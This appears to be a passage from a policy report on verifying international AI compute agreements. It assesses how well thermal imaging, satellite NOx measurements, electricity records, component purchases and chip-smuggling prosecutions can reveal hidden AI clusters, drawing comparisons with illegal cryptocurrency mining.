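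Satellites don't need permission to fly over a site, but one SatVu scene covers only 16 square kilometres, according to the company's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026). Covering a country the size of Germany once would take more than 22,000 scenes, and many would have to be repeated because of cloud. Thermal images are therefore better suited to checking a list of candidate sites than to making one. Scher and Thiergart would rather rely on tracking chips through the supply chain than hope to detect secret data centres.

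Repeated images of a candidate site could help rule out some innocent explanations. An office's chillers are mostly off on winter nights, while a cluster's coolers stay warm all year. Steady heat would therefore help rule out an office, but not a cold store, which also needs cooling around the clock. None of the SatVu or SynMax examples tests this on a small site. The smallest building in SynMax's surveys has a capacity of 50 MW, several times what 10,000 H100-equivalents need with any of the hardware compared earlier.

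### Exhaust from gas turbines

Some AI sites burn gas to generate their own electricity, and turbines are much easier to detect than coolers. Ordinary photographs could be enough to count the 35 turbines at Colossus 1, but thermal images taken from the air in April 2025 showed that 33 were giving off heat, according to Gas Outlook. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, commissioned the flight.

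Journalists later did the same with a drone at Southaven, Mississippi, where another group of turbines powers Colossus 2. Thermal footage from early 2026 in Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* shows more than a dozen turbines running without permits. In Floodlight's *Inside the reporting*, the reporter who flew the drone says the exhaust stacks looked like "giant burning candles". The reporter had several experts check the images.

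The Southaven turbines were also the source of the first AI data centre exhaust gas detected from orbit. Burning gas creates nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures one of them, nitrogen dioxide, every hour across the United States. Each of its pixels covers 2 by 4.5 km, so it can show a plume spreading downwind but not individual turbines.

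Gauld and colleagues compared April through July 2025, before the turbines started, with the same months of 2026. The average amount of nitrogen dioxide within 10 km was 50% higher in 2026. Wind speeds were only about 15% lower, and an older power plant nearby emitted too little to explain the change.

They then estimated the emissions for each two-week period. They rotated every image so that the wind blew in the same direction, then averaged the images so that the plume stood out and random variations cancelled out. After subtracting the pollution that was there before the turbines, they multiplied the amount of gas across the plume by the wind speed. At seven power plants with sensors in their chimneys, the same method gave results that were too low by a factor of 1.78, so they multiplied the Southaven estimates by that factor.

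The plume first appeared in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kg of nitrogen oxides per hour. After February 2026 the average was 870 kg per hour. The permit for the site's planned permanent turbines implies about 47 kg per hour. Emissions were higher because most of the turbines in use were temporary and lacked the catalysts that remove nitrogen oxides. Gauld and colleagues say their method could not detect emissions at the permitted level.

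By the study's estimate, the turbines without catalysts emitted 0.93 grams per hour for each kilowatt of capacity. At that rate, the first detection corresponds to about 570 MW of turbines. The smallest detectable source is somewhere between 47 and 530 kg per hour. But a single two-week estimate has a random error of 213 kg per hour, equivalent to about 230 MW of turbines without catalysts.

Most covert clusters would emit too little nitrogen oxide to detect this way. A cluster of GB200 racks equivalent to 100,000 H100s needs roughly 90 to 118 MW. Turbines without catalysts would emit about 84 to 110 kg of nitrogen oxides per hour to supply that power, around half the random error. A cluster a tenth the size would emit no more than 11 kg per hour. Averaging over many months might reveal the larger cluster, at least far from a city. But its owner could fit catalysts or buy electricity from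 the grid, and nitrogen oxides show only that something is burning.

### What rack density changes

Packing the same chips more tightly doesn't change their total heat, so a thermal image of the coolers looks the same for a dense layout as for a sparse one if both use the same coolers. Density also doesn't affect how much gas a site's turbines burn.

Rack density matters where it forces an owner to use outdoor cooling machines instead of blowing warm air out through the walls. At night those machines are warmer than the roof and easy to see in thermal images with small enough pixels. Wall vents leave little for a satellite to detect from above.

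The smaller, hotter coolers that warm coolant allows would stand out more in SatVu's images or a drone's, but not in Landsat's. With air moving at 2 metres per second, 1 MW could leave through 28 square metres of cooler with a 15°C rise in air temperature, or through 21 square metres with a 20°C rise. In a Landsat pixel, both would raise the average by about 0.04°C, because the smaller area cancels out the higher temperature. (At that rate a fully loaded 12 MW site would add about 0.5°C, the same order of magnitude as the 0.32°C in Uruguay.)

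An owner could try to avoid thermal detection by installing more coolers than necessary. Doubling the cooler area at the same air speed would halve the exhaust air's temperature rise, but ordinary photographs would show twice as much machinery. Air can leave a cooling tower little warmer than it entered, but the tower's water use and plume may reveal it. Heat discharged into a river or the sea wouldn't warm any outdoor coolers.

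More efficient chips help a violator more than any of these measures. If the owner of 10,000 H100s replaced them with Vera Rubin racks of the same 8-bit capacity, the temperature rise in a Landsat pixel would fall from about 0.5°C to 0.1°C, and a high-resolution image would contain three warm coolers instead of about thirteen.

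## Electricity records and the search for hidden cryptocurrency mines

Nearly all the heat that leaves a cluster entered the building as electricity, so an inspector with access to electricity records could look for clusters without photographing anything. The records could show which buildings use several megawatts day and night, but they are much less useful for telling a cluster from other customers with the same pattern. The best evidence on finding hidden computers through their electricity use comes from illegal cryptocurrency mining.

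### From the grid to the rack

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) describes how electricity usually reaches the racks in a data centre. It arrives at high voltage, and transformers lower the voltage. Large data centres have a substation for this. Distribution equipment then divides the power among the racks and the rest of the building. If the grid fails, batteries supply the racks for a few minutes until diesel generators start. The computing equipment uses 70 to 90% of the power, and cooling uses most of the rest.

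Dense racks need unusual equipment at the end of this route. An NVL72 rack has up to eight power shelves, according to an Nvidia post that AIwire (2025) republished. These flat units convert the building's alternating current (AC) into direct current (DC) at 54 volts, which copper bars carry to the trays. Nvidia expects this design to reach its physical limits above 200 kW per rack. Delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current, and a 1 MW rack at 54 volts would need about 18,500 amps. Its power shelves alone would take up 64 units of rack height, or about 2.8 metres.

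Nvidia plans to deliver power to its 1 MW racks at 800 volts DC from 2027, which cuts the current for each rack to 1,250 amps. In this design, equipment at the edge of the data centre converts 13,800-volt AC directly to 800-volt DC. The same conductors can carry 85% more power than with 415-volt AC, and the design needs 45% less copper. Operators can make the change in stages. StorageReview's *NVIDIA moves 800 VDC power architecture from concept to production* gives 2029 as the target for the last stage, in which electronic solid-state transformers replace the conventional transformers and switchgear.

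StorageReview also gives 330 kW per rack for the generation of power equipment that supports Vera Rubin, nearly twice the 180 kW derived earlier. This is more likely the most the equipment can deliver than what the racks draw all the time, because at 330 kW per rack Nvidia's 40,000 accelerators would need 183 MW, far above the 100 MW it advertises. If the racks did draw that much all the time, the 16 that match 10,000 H100s would need 5.3 MW instead of 2.9 MW.

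Rack density changes the wiring inside the building but not the size of the grid connection, so almost everything that distinguishes a dense cluster's power supply from a factory's is indoors. From outside, an observer can see the substation, transformers, cables and backup generators. A foundry with the same load needs a similar substation, and hospitals also have generators. A row of large generators is more suggestive, but a violator who only trains models could probably do without them, because a training job can resume from its last saved copy after an outage. The conversion equipment for 800-volt racks might become a signature if operators put it outdoors, but it is too early to know how distinctive it will look.

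### What a meter can show

A utility often learns about a large customer before the customer uses any electricity, because someone has to apply for the connection. A request for 10 MW at a small warehouse would look odd, but a violator could take over a site that already has a large connection. According to the US Energy Information Administration's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), two of the biggest cryptocurrency mines in the United States took over such a site, a former aluminium smelter in Rockdale, Texas. Their operators say each mine can require up to 500 MW.

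The size of an electrical connection gives only a rough idea of how many accelerators it serves. Operators used to reserve enough power for every rack to reach its peak at once. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* describes newer software that moves power between racks within a fixed site-wide limit. This lets the owner run more accelerators on the same connection.

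Once the cluster is running, the meter shows a load that hardly changes between day and night. Engineers measure steadiness with the load factor:

load factor = average load ÷ peak load

An office complex that draws 10 MW for ten hours a day and 3 MW for the other fourteen has a load factor of 59%. A cluster that trains models around the clock would be much closer to 100%. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a high, flat load as the main electrical signature of a computing site, but note that cold stores, telephone exchanges and continuous industrial processes also have one.

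Training can also make power use swing rapidly, because the accelerators calculate at the same time and then many of them wait while they exchange results. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Starts to Tackle GPU Power Smoothing with the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* describes the load as a series of peaks and valleys. NVIDIA says its research with Microsoft and OpenAI documents oscillations large enough to affect the grid.

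These swings would be the most informative part of the electrical record. There is no reason for a cold store's power draw to rise and fall like a training job's, and the machines in a cryptocurrency mine don't have to wait for one another. But smart meters typically record totals every 15 minutes to an hour, which averages the swings away. An inspector would need an instrument that takes readings more often, installed on the line that supplies the building.

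### How newer racks hide the swings

Nvidia now builds power smoothing into its GB300 racks and is adding it to GB200 racks. This is meant to protect the grid, where sudden changes in load can disturb other customers' voltage. Nvidia says it can reduce peak grid demand by up to 30%.

NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes how the GB300 NVL72 steadies its power draw. When a job starts, a power limit makes the load rise gradually. While the job runs, capacitors in the power shelves charge when the GPUs use less power and discharge when they use more. If the GPUs go idle, the system burns power to keep the load level. If work doesn't resume, it lets the load fall slowly.

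The capacitors can cover only very short pauses. eeNews Europe's *Nvidia details AI power supply adds Innoscience GaN* gives their capacity as 65 joules per GPU, enough to cover a 1 kW change in a GPU's power use for 65 milliseconds. To cover longer pauses, an operator must deliberately waste power or add batteries, which Nvidia includes in its 800-volt designs. A violator may consider wasting electricity a cheap way to hide a training job.

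An engineer told Utility Dive that the technology is "a moderate big deal" but is limited to Nvidia's high-end systems. Owners of older servers would have to smooth the load another way, such as with batteries. Dense racks are therefore easier to hide on this measure, though the advantage comes from their power supplies rather than their density.

Smoothing doesn't remove the swings inside the rack, so an inspector with a sensor there could still see them. Even then, Scher and Thiergart expect that a chip's work would be difficult to classify from its power use if a state were trying to mislead inspectors.

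### Other customers with the same load

Without the swings, a searcher can look only for a large, steady load, which many customers have. Pilz and Heim estimated in July 2023 that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, with 70% confidence in each range. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the count above 10 MW is probably too low because it misses some company-owned and Chinese sites. The count also predates much of the AI building boom.

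The next table combines these estimates with Koopmanschap and Barten's examples of other customers that use power continuously.

| Steady load | Data centres above this size worldwide, 2023 | Other customers with similar loads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 335–1,325 | cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and universities |
| 1 MW | no separate estimate | hospitals, hotels, cold stores, telephone exchanges, supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration |
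| 100 kW | 10,000–30,000 | mid-sized businesses, of which the United States has millions |

Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest of these to rule out because they are also buildings full of computers. EIA identified 137 mines in the United States. It had maximum power figures for 101 of them, which totaled 10,275 MW, or about 100 MW each on average.

Few enough sites draw a steady 10 MW that a government could list all those in its territory and visit each one. Most would be easy to explain by the goods they ship, such as metal from a smelter or paper from a mill. At 1 MW, the list would be far longer, and an ordinary cold store could use that much power by itself.

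More efficient chips therefore help a violator, because a cluster that draws less power falls in a more crowded part of the list. A site with the computing capacity of 10,000 H100s needs 17 to 20 MW if it uses H100s, but only 4 to 4.6 MW if it uses Vera Rubin chips.

### Who holds the records

Utilities hold the meter readings and connection agreements, and even a friendly government may not have them in one place. EIA compiled its list of mines from trade publications, company reports, news articles, internet searches and miners' replies to members of Congress. It says mines are hard to identify among millions of customers, and that miners often relocate for cheaper power.

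Truthout's *Crypto Mining May Use More Electricity Than the Entire State of Washington* reports that data on large mines is often held in private contracts with utilities. EIA can legally require major energy users to provide information, and in early 2024 it planned a compulsory monthly survey of miners, which it later discontinued. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still listed better tracking of mines as only an option for the federal government in April 2026.

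A foreign inspector has even less access. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that utility monitoring depends on the utility's cooperation, and a state can tell its utilities not to cooperate. The state could also hand over records that attribute the cluster's load to a factory. The inspector couldn't detect this deception from national totals. In Iran, where demand exceeds 70,000 MW, a 10 MW cluster would be about 0.014% of that.

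### Illegal mines in Malaysia, Thailand and Iran

Malaysia has some of the most detailed public figures on hidden computers. Cryptocurrency mining is legal there if the operator pays its electricity bills and taxes, but many miners bypass the meter. The energy ministry told parliament that miners had used electricity illegally at 13,827 premises between 2020 and August 2025, costing the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, 4.57 billion ringgit (Eng, *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told*).

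The utility looks for spikes in demand and signs of tampering, according to The Star's *Power theft from crypto mining cost TNB RM5.14bil since 2020* (2025). It also keeps a database of suspected premises, with their owners and tenants. In a pilot project, it has installed meters on the transformers that supply groups of customers. These allow a simple comparison:

unexplained power = transformer output − total of customers' meters − normal losses

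If the result is large, someone nearby is probably stealing electricity, and inspectors have only a few streets to search.

Police then use cruder methods to find the building. In *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1 bil of electricity from Malaysia grid*, Weeks, Chan and Ismail describe police flying drones over shops and empty houses to look for unexpected heat, and using handheld sensors to detect irregular power use. Some residents complained of strange bird noises, which turned out to be recordings that miners played to cover the sound of their machines. Miners also install heat shields and move often. Weeks and colleagues don't say how many mines each method found.

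Most of the mines are tiny compared with AI clusters. Malaysian authorities seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). That is about 25 machines per raid. Seizure figures from Iran imply about 3.3 kW per machine, so an average Malaysian raid uncovered roughly 80 kW of equipment, less than one NVL72 rack uses.

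By February 2025, Iran's state utility, Tavanir, had confiscated more than 240,000 machines using about 800 MW (bne IntelliNews, *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount*, 2025). Sites were often even smaller than in Malaysia. WANA's *Iran ranks fourth in global cryptocurrency mining* lists 104 farms in Tehran Province with 1,465 machines and a total load of 3,359 kW. One reason is that miners spread their machines over several rented flats to avoid detection (Naharnet, 2024).

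| Case | Sites | Machines | Average power per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, 2022 to May 2026 | 3,049 raids | 75,578 | about 80 kW (derived) |
| Johor, Malaysia, July 2026 | 4 | 71 | about 60 kW (derived) |
| Tehran Province | 104 | 1,465 | 32 kW |
| Early Iranian crackdown, 18 months | 1,620 | not given | about 150 kW |
| Largest early seizure in Iran | 1 | 7,000 | about 15 MW (derived) |

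The early Iranian total comes from Unlock Blockchain, whose figures for another seizure imply about 2.1 kW per machine. At that rate, the farm of 7,000 machines in Blockworks' *It's Over 9,000* would have used about 15 MW, slightly less than a site with 10,000 H100s would use. The farm shows that a hidden site of that size can run for at least a while, even when the authorities are looking for it.

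Tips from the public matter in Iran too. One mine caused voltage drops across its area, and Iran International reports that residents complained. Tavanir's chief executive promised $725 rewards for reporting unlicensed mines.

There is little information on how long mines run before they are discovered. Malaysiakini's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that in the Johor case, the machines had run around the clock in four rented premises for about a month before police raided them. Tenaga's losses suggest that many other mines last longer. They average about 330,000 ringgit per site, which would pay for an 80 kW mine to run for about 11 months at an assumed price of half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour. This estimate is rough because a few large mines could account for much of the loss.

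The number of mines that authorities miss is even less certain. When Tavanir announced its seizure of 240,000 machines, an estimated three times as many were still running, which would mean that it had found only a quarter. But estimates for Iran range from about 230,000 unlicensed machines in December 2024 to more than 900,000 machines in mid-2025.

The higher figure comes from a 2,400 MW fall in national demand during an internet outage amid the conflict with Israel. According to Iran International, Tavanir attributed the fall to hidden mines going offline. The war and the outage would also have closed offices and factories, so mines may explain only part of the fall.

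Records can also be wrong because someone has falsified them or ignored wrongdoing. In Malaysia, Khoo and Yunus report 85 cases in which someone else had misused the suspects' identities. Thai investigators broke up three networks in 2025 and seized more than 6,390 machines. They sent case files on seven electricity authority officials and one law enforcement official to anti-corruption authorities, according to the Department of Special Investigation's *DSI conducted further investigation for Chinese grey capital* (2026).

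### How far the comparison holds

The mining cases show that a determined government can find thousands of small computing sites on its own territory. AI clusters would probably be harder to find, because electricity theft gave the authorities a clue that a paying customer wouldn't leave. A cluster with a legal connection would create no gap between the transformer's meter and the customers' meters, and no unexplained voltage drops. The US mines are a closer comparison in this respect, because EIA was looking for ordinary businesses and had to rely mainly on what they and the press had published.

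Mining machines are also easier to hear. Air-cooled machines need fans, which are so loud that some Malaysian miners played bird recordings to mask them, and the recordings drew complaints. Vera Rubin racks have no fans, so a liquid-cooled cluster would make less noise inside the building, although its outdoor coolers would still be audible.

In another way, dense racks are harder to hide than mines. Mining machines work independently, so a miner can spread them across many flats. An NVL72 rack needs at least 120 kW at a single point, nearly four times the load of the average mining farm in Tehran Province. That is too much for an ordinary flat and would require a commercial connection. By contrast, two air-cooled servers with 16 H100s in total need only about 20 kW.

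High rack density therefore makes a cluster slightly harder to hide at the lowest proposed threshold, if the violator uses a complete NVL72 rack. It makes no difference for clusters of several megawatts, which need a large electrical connection at any rack density.

The biggest difference from a state hiding its own cluster is that the Malaysian and Iranian governments wanted to find the mines. A state hiding its own cluster could install a proper connection, keep it out of the records and order the police to stay away. If private criminals in Thailand could apparently get help from officials, a government should be able to get it much more easily. The mining cases are therefore better evidence about a company hiding a cluster from its own government than about a government hiding one from other countries.

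Inspectors could get around false records by putting their own meters on substations and transformers. They would then have independent measurements of every large load on the grid, but the agreement would have to give them that access.

### Generating power on site

A violator can avoid the utility by generating electricity on site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a relatively straightforward way to evade power monitoring at any scale, and note that policies encouraging data centres to supply their own power could make on-site generation look normal.

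The generators still need fuel. If a diesel generator produces 4 kilowatt-hours per litre, a 4 MW site burns 24,000 litres a day and a 10 MW site burns 60,000, or about two large tanker loads. Gas from a pipeline would avoid the deliveries but would leave records with the gas company instead of the electricity company. Some cryptocurrency miners have avoided both fuel deliveries and gas company records by setting up beside gas wells and burning methane that the well's owner would otherwise have flared.

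A cluster could also bypass the public grid by connecting directly to an existing power station, as one mine in Pennsylvania does with a nuclear plant. The power station's own records may still reveal the electricity use. EIA tracked five small US power plants where miners had set up. From 2021, the plants' combined output rose sharply, and they used a larger share of it on site. EIA already knew from press articles and company reports which plants to examine, and the plants had to report their output to the government.

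## Purchases, shipments and smuggling cases

An owner who generates electricity on site and disguises the cooling still has to obtain the hardware. A purchase record identifies that hardware far more precisely than an electricity meter or a thermal image, but it may list a false buyer or destination. Prosecutors say this happened repeatedly in the smuggling cases of 2025 and 2026. Those cases involved servers, circuit boards and loose chips, and prosecutors don't describe a complete liquid-cooled rack in any of them.

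### Parts for a liquid-cooled rack

The table lists what a liquid-cooled rack and its building need besides chips, with examples of makers. Leak-proof couplings join each tray to the manifold, and copper bars called busbars carry power to the trays. The last column is a judgement based mainly on who else buys each item.

| Item | Examples of makers | Other buyers | Value for finding a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
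| Cold plates | Cooler Master, AVC, Boyd | makers of lasers, electric vehicles and other computers | high if shaped for a particular accelerator, otherwise low |
| Manifolds | CoolIT, Boyd, Supermicro | other liquid-cooled computing | medium |
| CDUs | Vertiv, Motivair, Supermicro | other liquid-cooled computing | medium |
| Leak-proof couplings | Stäubli, CPC, Parker Hannifin | factories, makers of medical equipment | low |
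| Treated coolant | Dow and many other chemical companies | building services, food factories | almost none |
| Busbars and power shelves | Delta, Lite-On, Amphenol | cloud data centres, telecom companies | medium for the 1,400-amp version |
| Trained installers | server makers, specialist contractors | other liquid-cooled data centres | medium, as witnesses |
| Strong floor | local builders | factories, warehouses | almost none |

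Several established companies make each part, so inspectors couldn't track supply by watching just one factory. Chinese companies make these parts too. In Shenzhen, Envicool sells cold plates, manifolds, couplings and coolant distribution units, and Megmeet makes power supplies for AI racks.

A 1.8-tonne rack puts about 2.8 tonnes on each square metre directly beneath it, or 1.4 tonnes if the floor spreads the load over the rack's share of the aisles. Both figures exceed the 250 to 500 kg per square metre that designers typically allow for in an office. But a violator could use the ground floor of an industrial building, since the concrete slab of a warehouse routinely carries forklifts and loaded shelving.

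The owner of an NVL72 rack doesn't usually order most of these parts separately. Lenovo fits the liquid cooling at the factory and tests the complete rack again before delivery. In *NVIDIA Blackwell Solutions*, Supermicro also advertises that it tests whole racks and clusters before shipping. The cold plates, manifolds and power shelves therefore show up in the rack maker's purchases, not the owner's. Someone who bought loose accelerators and built liquid-cooled racks around them would have to order the parts directly, and an order for thousands of cold plates shaped for Blackwell chips would be hard to explain. That buyer could avoid the problem by using air-cooled servers.

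The CDU is the most useful part to track because the owner often buys it separately, but a violator wouldn't need many. One 1.8 MW unit can cool about ten Vera Rubin racks at 180 kW each. Together, those racks provide nearly 6,400 H100-equivalents, which is above Miotti and colleagues' prohibition threshold of about 5,000. ServerNews reports that Supermicro supplies its Vera Rubin systems with a spare CDU, so a cluster of this size would need two.

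An order for two CDUs could easily come from a legitimate buyer. ASUS, a Taiwanese computer maker, describes a telecom company that wanted powerful AI servers at urban sites with very little space and strict noise limits. ASUS demonstrated that a single CDU could serve racks of B300 servers there. A violator could place the same order, and a search for suspicious purchases would find many companies like this one.

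Inspectors would learn most from records of complete racks and of cold plates made for particular chips. Records of coolant distribution units and high-current power shelves could provide supporting evidence, especially if one buyer ordered both for a building with no declared cluster. Orders for glycol, pipes, couplings or flooring would not stand out.

### Moving and installing a rack

An Nvidia DGX H100 server weighs about 130 kg, so a small crew with lifting equipment can install it. A Vera Rubin rack weighs about 1.8 tonnes, according to ServerNews' *Фото дня* (2026), a report on a delivery to Microsoft. The rack is also fragile and needs special transport and a site prepared for the load. Future AMD racks will weigh close to 5 tonnes.

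Each Vera Rubin rack is more awkward to move than an H100 server, but the total load is much lighter. The 1,250 servers in a 10,000-H100 cluster weigh about 163 tonnes without their cabinets, while the 16 Vera Rubin racks that match them weigh about 29 tonnes. Two large lorries could carry that weight.

Random customs checks would be less likely to catch a cluster shipped as fewer items. If each rack or server crossed the border separately and officers opened one crate in twenty at random, they would have a 44% chance of missing all 16 Vera Rubin racks, a 6% chance of missing all 55 GB200 racks, and almost no chance of missing all 1,250 servers. In practice, goods travel in batches and officers choose what to open, so a heavy crate marked as fragile might attract more attention than an ordinary box. The racks can be described as both compact and conspicuous because the first claim is about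 the size of the whole cargo and the second is about how each crate looks.

A smuggler could also take a rack apart. By Lenovo's figures, the trays of a GB300 rack weigh less than about 30 kg each on average, light enough for two people to lift one. But the owner would lose the benefit of the factory tests and have to reconnect the coolant, power and copper links between the accelerators. This would take skilled workers, though a government or a large technology company could find them.

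Installing dense racks can be quick. QCT (2025), a Taiwanese-owned server maker, shipped a GB200 NVL72 to an American customer at the end of March 2025, and it was running in May. In Taiwan, two companies took 45 working days to convert a hall designed for 20 kW racks to hold liquid-cooled racks above 100 kW, according to TechNode Global's *Zettabyte and Chief Telecom Retrofit Legacy Data Center into GB300-Compatibility AI Hub*. Both examples are promotional, and a secret project might take longer. Still, inspectors who rely on seeing construction may have only a couple of months to notice a conversion, and most of the work is indoors.

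ServerNews reports that Supermicro's staff help Vera Rubin customers with every stage from studying the site to installing the racks. The maker's engineers may visit later to repair leaks or replace trays. These outsiders would know the address and roughly how much hardware was there, and the maker would have records of serial numbers, service visits and warranty claims.

The technicians who install cooling parts could be more useful to inspectors than the parts themselves. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work. They treat satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements. A state could train its own technicians and refuse outside service, but a private company would find that harder.

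Nvidia says it doesn't service smuggled products and has argued that this makes smuggling unattractive. In a statement on the Supermicro case, the company called unlawful diversion to China a losing proposition (Choudhury, 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*). The lack of support should matter more for a liquid-cooled rack than for a standard server, since a leak or a faulty link can disable equipment that 72 accelerators share. But smugglers have continued to find buyers, so the prospect of losing support doesn't deter everyone.

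### What smugglers have moved

The best-documented cases concern US export controls, which require a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. The table combines charges, guilty pleas and prosecutors' estimates. Each account is an allegation unless the defendant has pleaded guilty or been convicted.

| Case | Form of hardware | Quantity or value | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa, 2025 | loose chips and complete computers | 400 A100s, 50 H200s, ten computers with H100s | the A100s reached China; police stopped the rest |
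| Houston, 2025 | boards with eight accelerators | $160 million bought or sought | about $50 million reached China |
| Supermicro, March 2026 | servers | $2.5 billion bought | at least $510 million reached China |
| Taiwan, August 2026 | B300 servers | 130 | 74 reached China |
| California, October 2026 | servers | more than $300 million | allegedly sent to China |

The Tampa company Janford Realtor bought the chips but never took part in a property deal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). In a March 2026 case, three people allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company and planned to route them through Thailand. The Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes the goods only as computer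 chips.

The boards in the Houston case held accelerators but came without the rest of the server, so the buyer in China must have had another source for the casing, power supplies and cooling. Court documents reported by The Wire China describe a $55.6 million order to Lenovo for 300 boards, with 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s in total. That is eight accelerators per board, at about $23,000 per accelerator. At the same price, the $160 million in the case would buy about 6,900 accelerators. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth got through, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. That would be around 2,200 accelerators.

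Businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in the Houston case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the goods were shipped under false descriptions, and some carried the label of a nonexistent company. A customs database would have recorded those shipments as generic computer parts.

The largest case involves Supermicro servers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of the servers in 2024 and 2025 and falsely claimed to be the end user. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes, and at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

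The defendants allegedly hid the missing servers from auditors by displaying thousands of non-working replicas. An audit in August 2025 counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). If the replicas stood in for 2,107 real servers with eight accelerators each, about 17,000 accelerators were missing. That would be enough for a cluster above Miotti and colleagues' prohibition threshold, although prosecutors describe several customers rather than a single cluster. One defendant pleaded guilty in November 2026, one pleaded not guilty and one is at large. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

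An NVL72 rack would be harder to fake than a boxed server, at least if the inspector asked to see it running, because the replica would need working pumps and a 120 kW load. But an inspector could also catch the alleged deception with ordinary servers by switching a few on. At any rack density, a count is reliable only if someone checks that the machines work.

Taiwan's case is the most informative about the choice of hardware because it involves recent chips that were also available in liquid-cooled racks. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 servers were exported: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly to China and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Another 56 servers never left Taiwan. The 74 servers hold eight accelerators each, for a total of 592, or roughly 1,500 H100-equivalents. If each server drew 14.5 kW, like Nvidia's own B300 server, together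 they would draw just over 1 MW. In one building, they would form a cluster smaller than two of the sites that Clymer's satellite classifier missed.

According to the prosecutors, company staff must visit the customer's site for orders of more than eight high-end servers. Eight B300 servers provide about 160 H100-equivalents, ten times Scher and colleagues' monitoring threshold, so a treaty with that threshold would need stricter checks. One NVL72 rack holds as many accelerators as nine of these servers, so an order for one rack would trigger a visit if the rule counted accelerators.

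The visits didn't prevent the exports. SETN's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* (2026) reports that the suspects allegedly used a fictitious lease and made it look as though a server room was operating. The nine defendants include an Nvidia manager, whom prosecutors accuse of authorising the release of the accelerators, and two people from Supermicro. Supermicro describes the two as former employees and says its cooperation with the authorities led to their arrests.

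Investigators came across the Taiwanese scheme while working on a drug case, according to SETN. The US announcements of the Supermicro, Houston and Tampa cases don't explain what first led investigators to the suspects. They mention false documents, messages, money transfers and security camera recordings. None of these accounts mentions cooling, weight or electricity use.

Complete racks may be absent from the cases for several reasons. NVL72 racks were new or not yet on sale during much of the period, and smugglers may have wanted hardware that fits ordinary Chinese data centres. Racks may also be too awkward to smuggle, or the people who smuggle them may be better at avoiding arrest. The Taiwanese case slightly favours the explanations based on convenience, since the buyers could have sought GB300 racks, but one case is too little to show that density deterred them.

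### Dismantled servers and the Senate hearing

The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2025 that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was using thousands of smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. According to its unnamed sources, intermediaries installed servers in data centres outside China, waited until suppliers had inspected them, then took them apart and shipped the parts. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom" data centres and called the idea "farfetched", but promised to follow up any tips.

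The later charges make Nvidia's reply less persuasive. In both the Supermicro and Taiwanese cases, staged premises allegedly convinced inspectors that the hardware was still there. Neither case confirms that DeepSeek received dismantled servers. If the report about DeepSeek is right, inspectors would have to return after installation, because a genuine cluster could pass one inspection and then be dismantled and removed.

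Nvidia's position on smuggling in general has since changed. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time Huang had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China.

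Nvidia chief Jensen Huang said the company had complied with export controls and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). An Nvidia accelerator may pass through a server maker, a reseller, a shipping company and a cloud provider before anyone uses it. If Nvidia can't tell where its products end up, a treaty inspector would be unwise to rely on its sales records alone.

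### Tracking parts, shipments and payments

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that governments look for violations by analysing customs data for unexplained movements of important components. For example, a region might import far more accelerators than its declared sites need. They also suggest that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and compare them with customs records.

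Wasil and colleagues cite existing programmes that do similar work. Under Blue Lantern, the US State Department checks buyers of American arms before granting a licence, before shipment and after delivery. In the early 2010s, a bank's report of suspicious activity helped uncover an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million.

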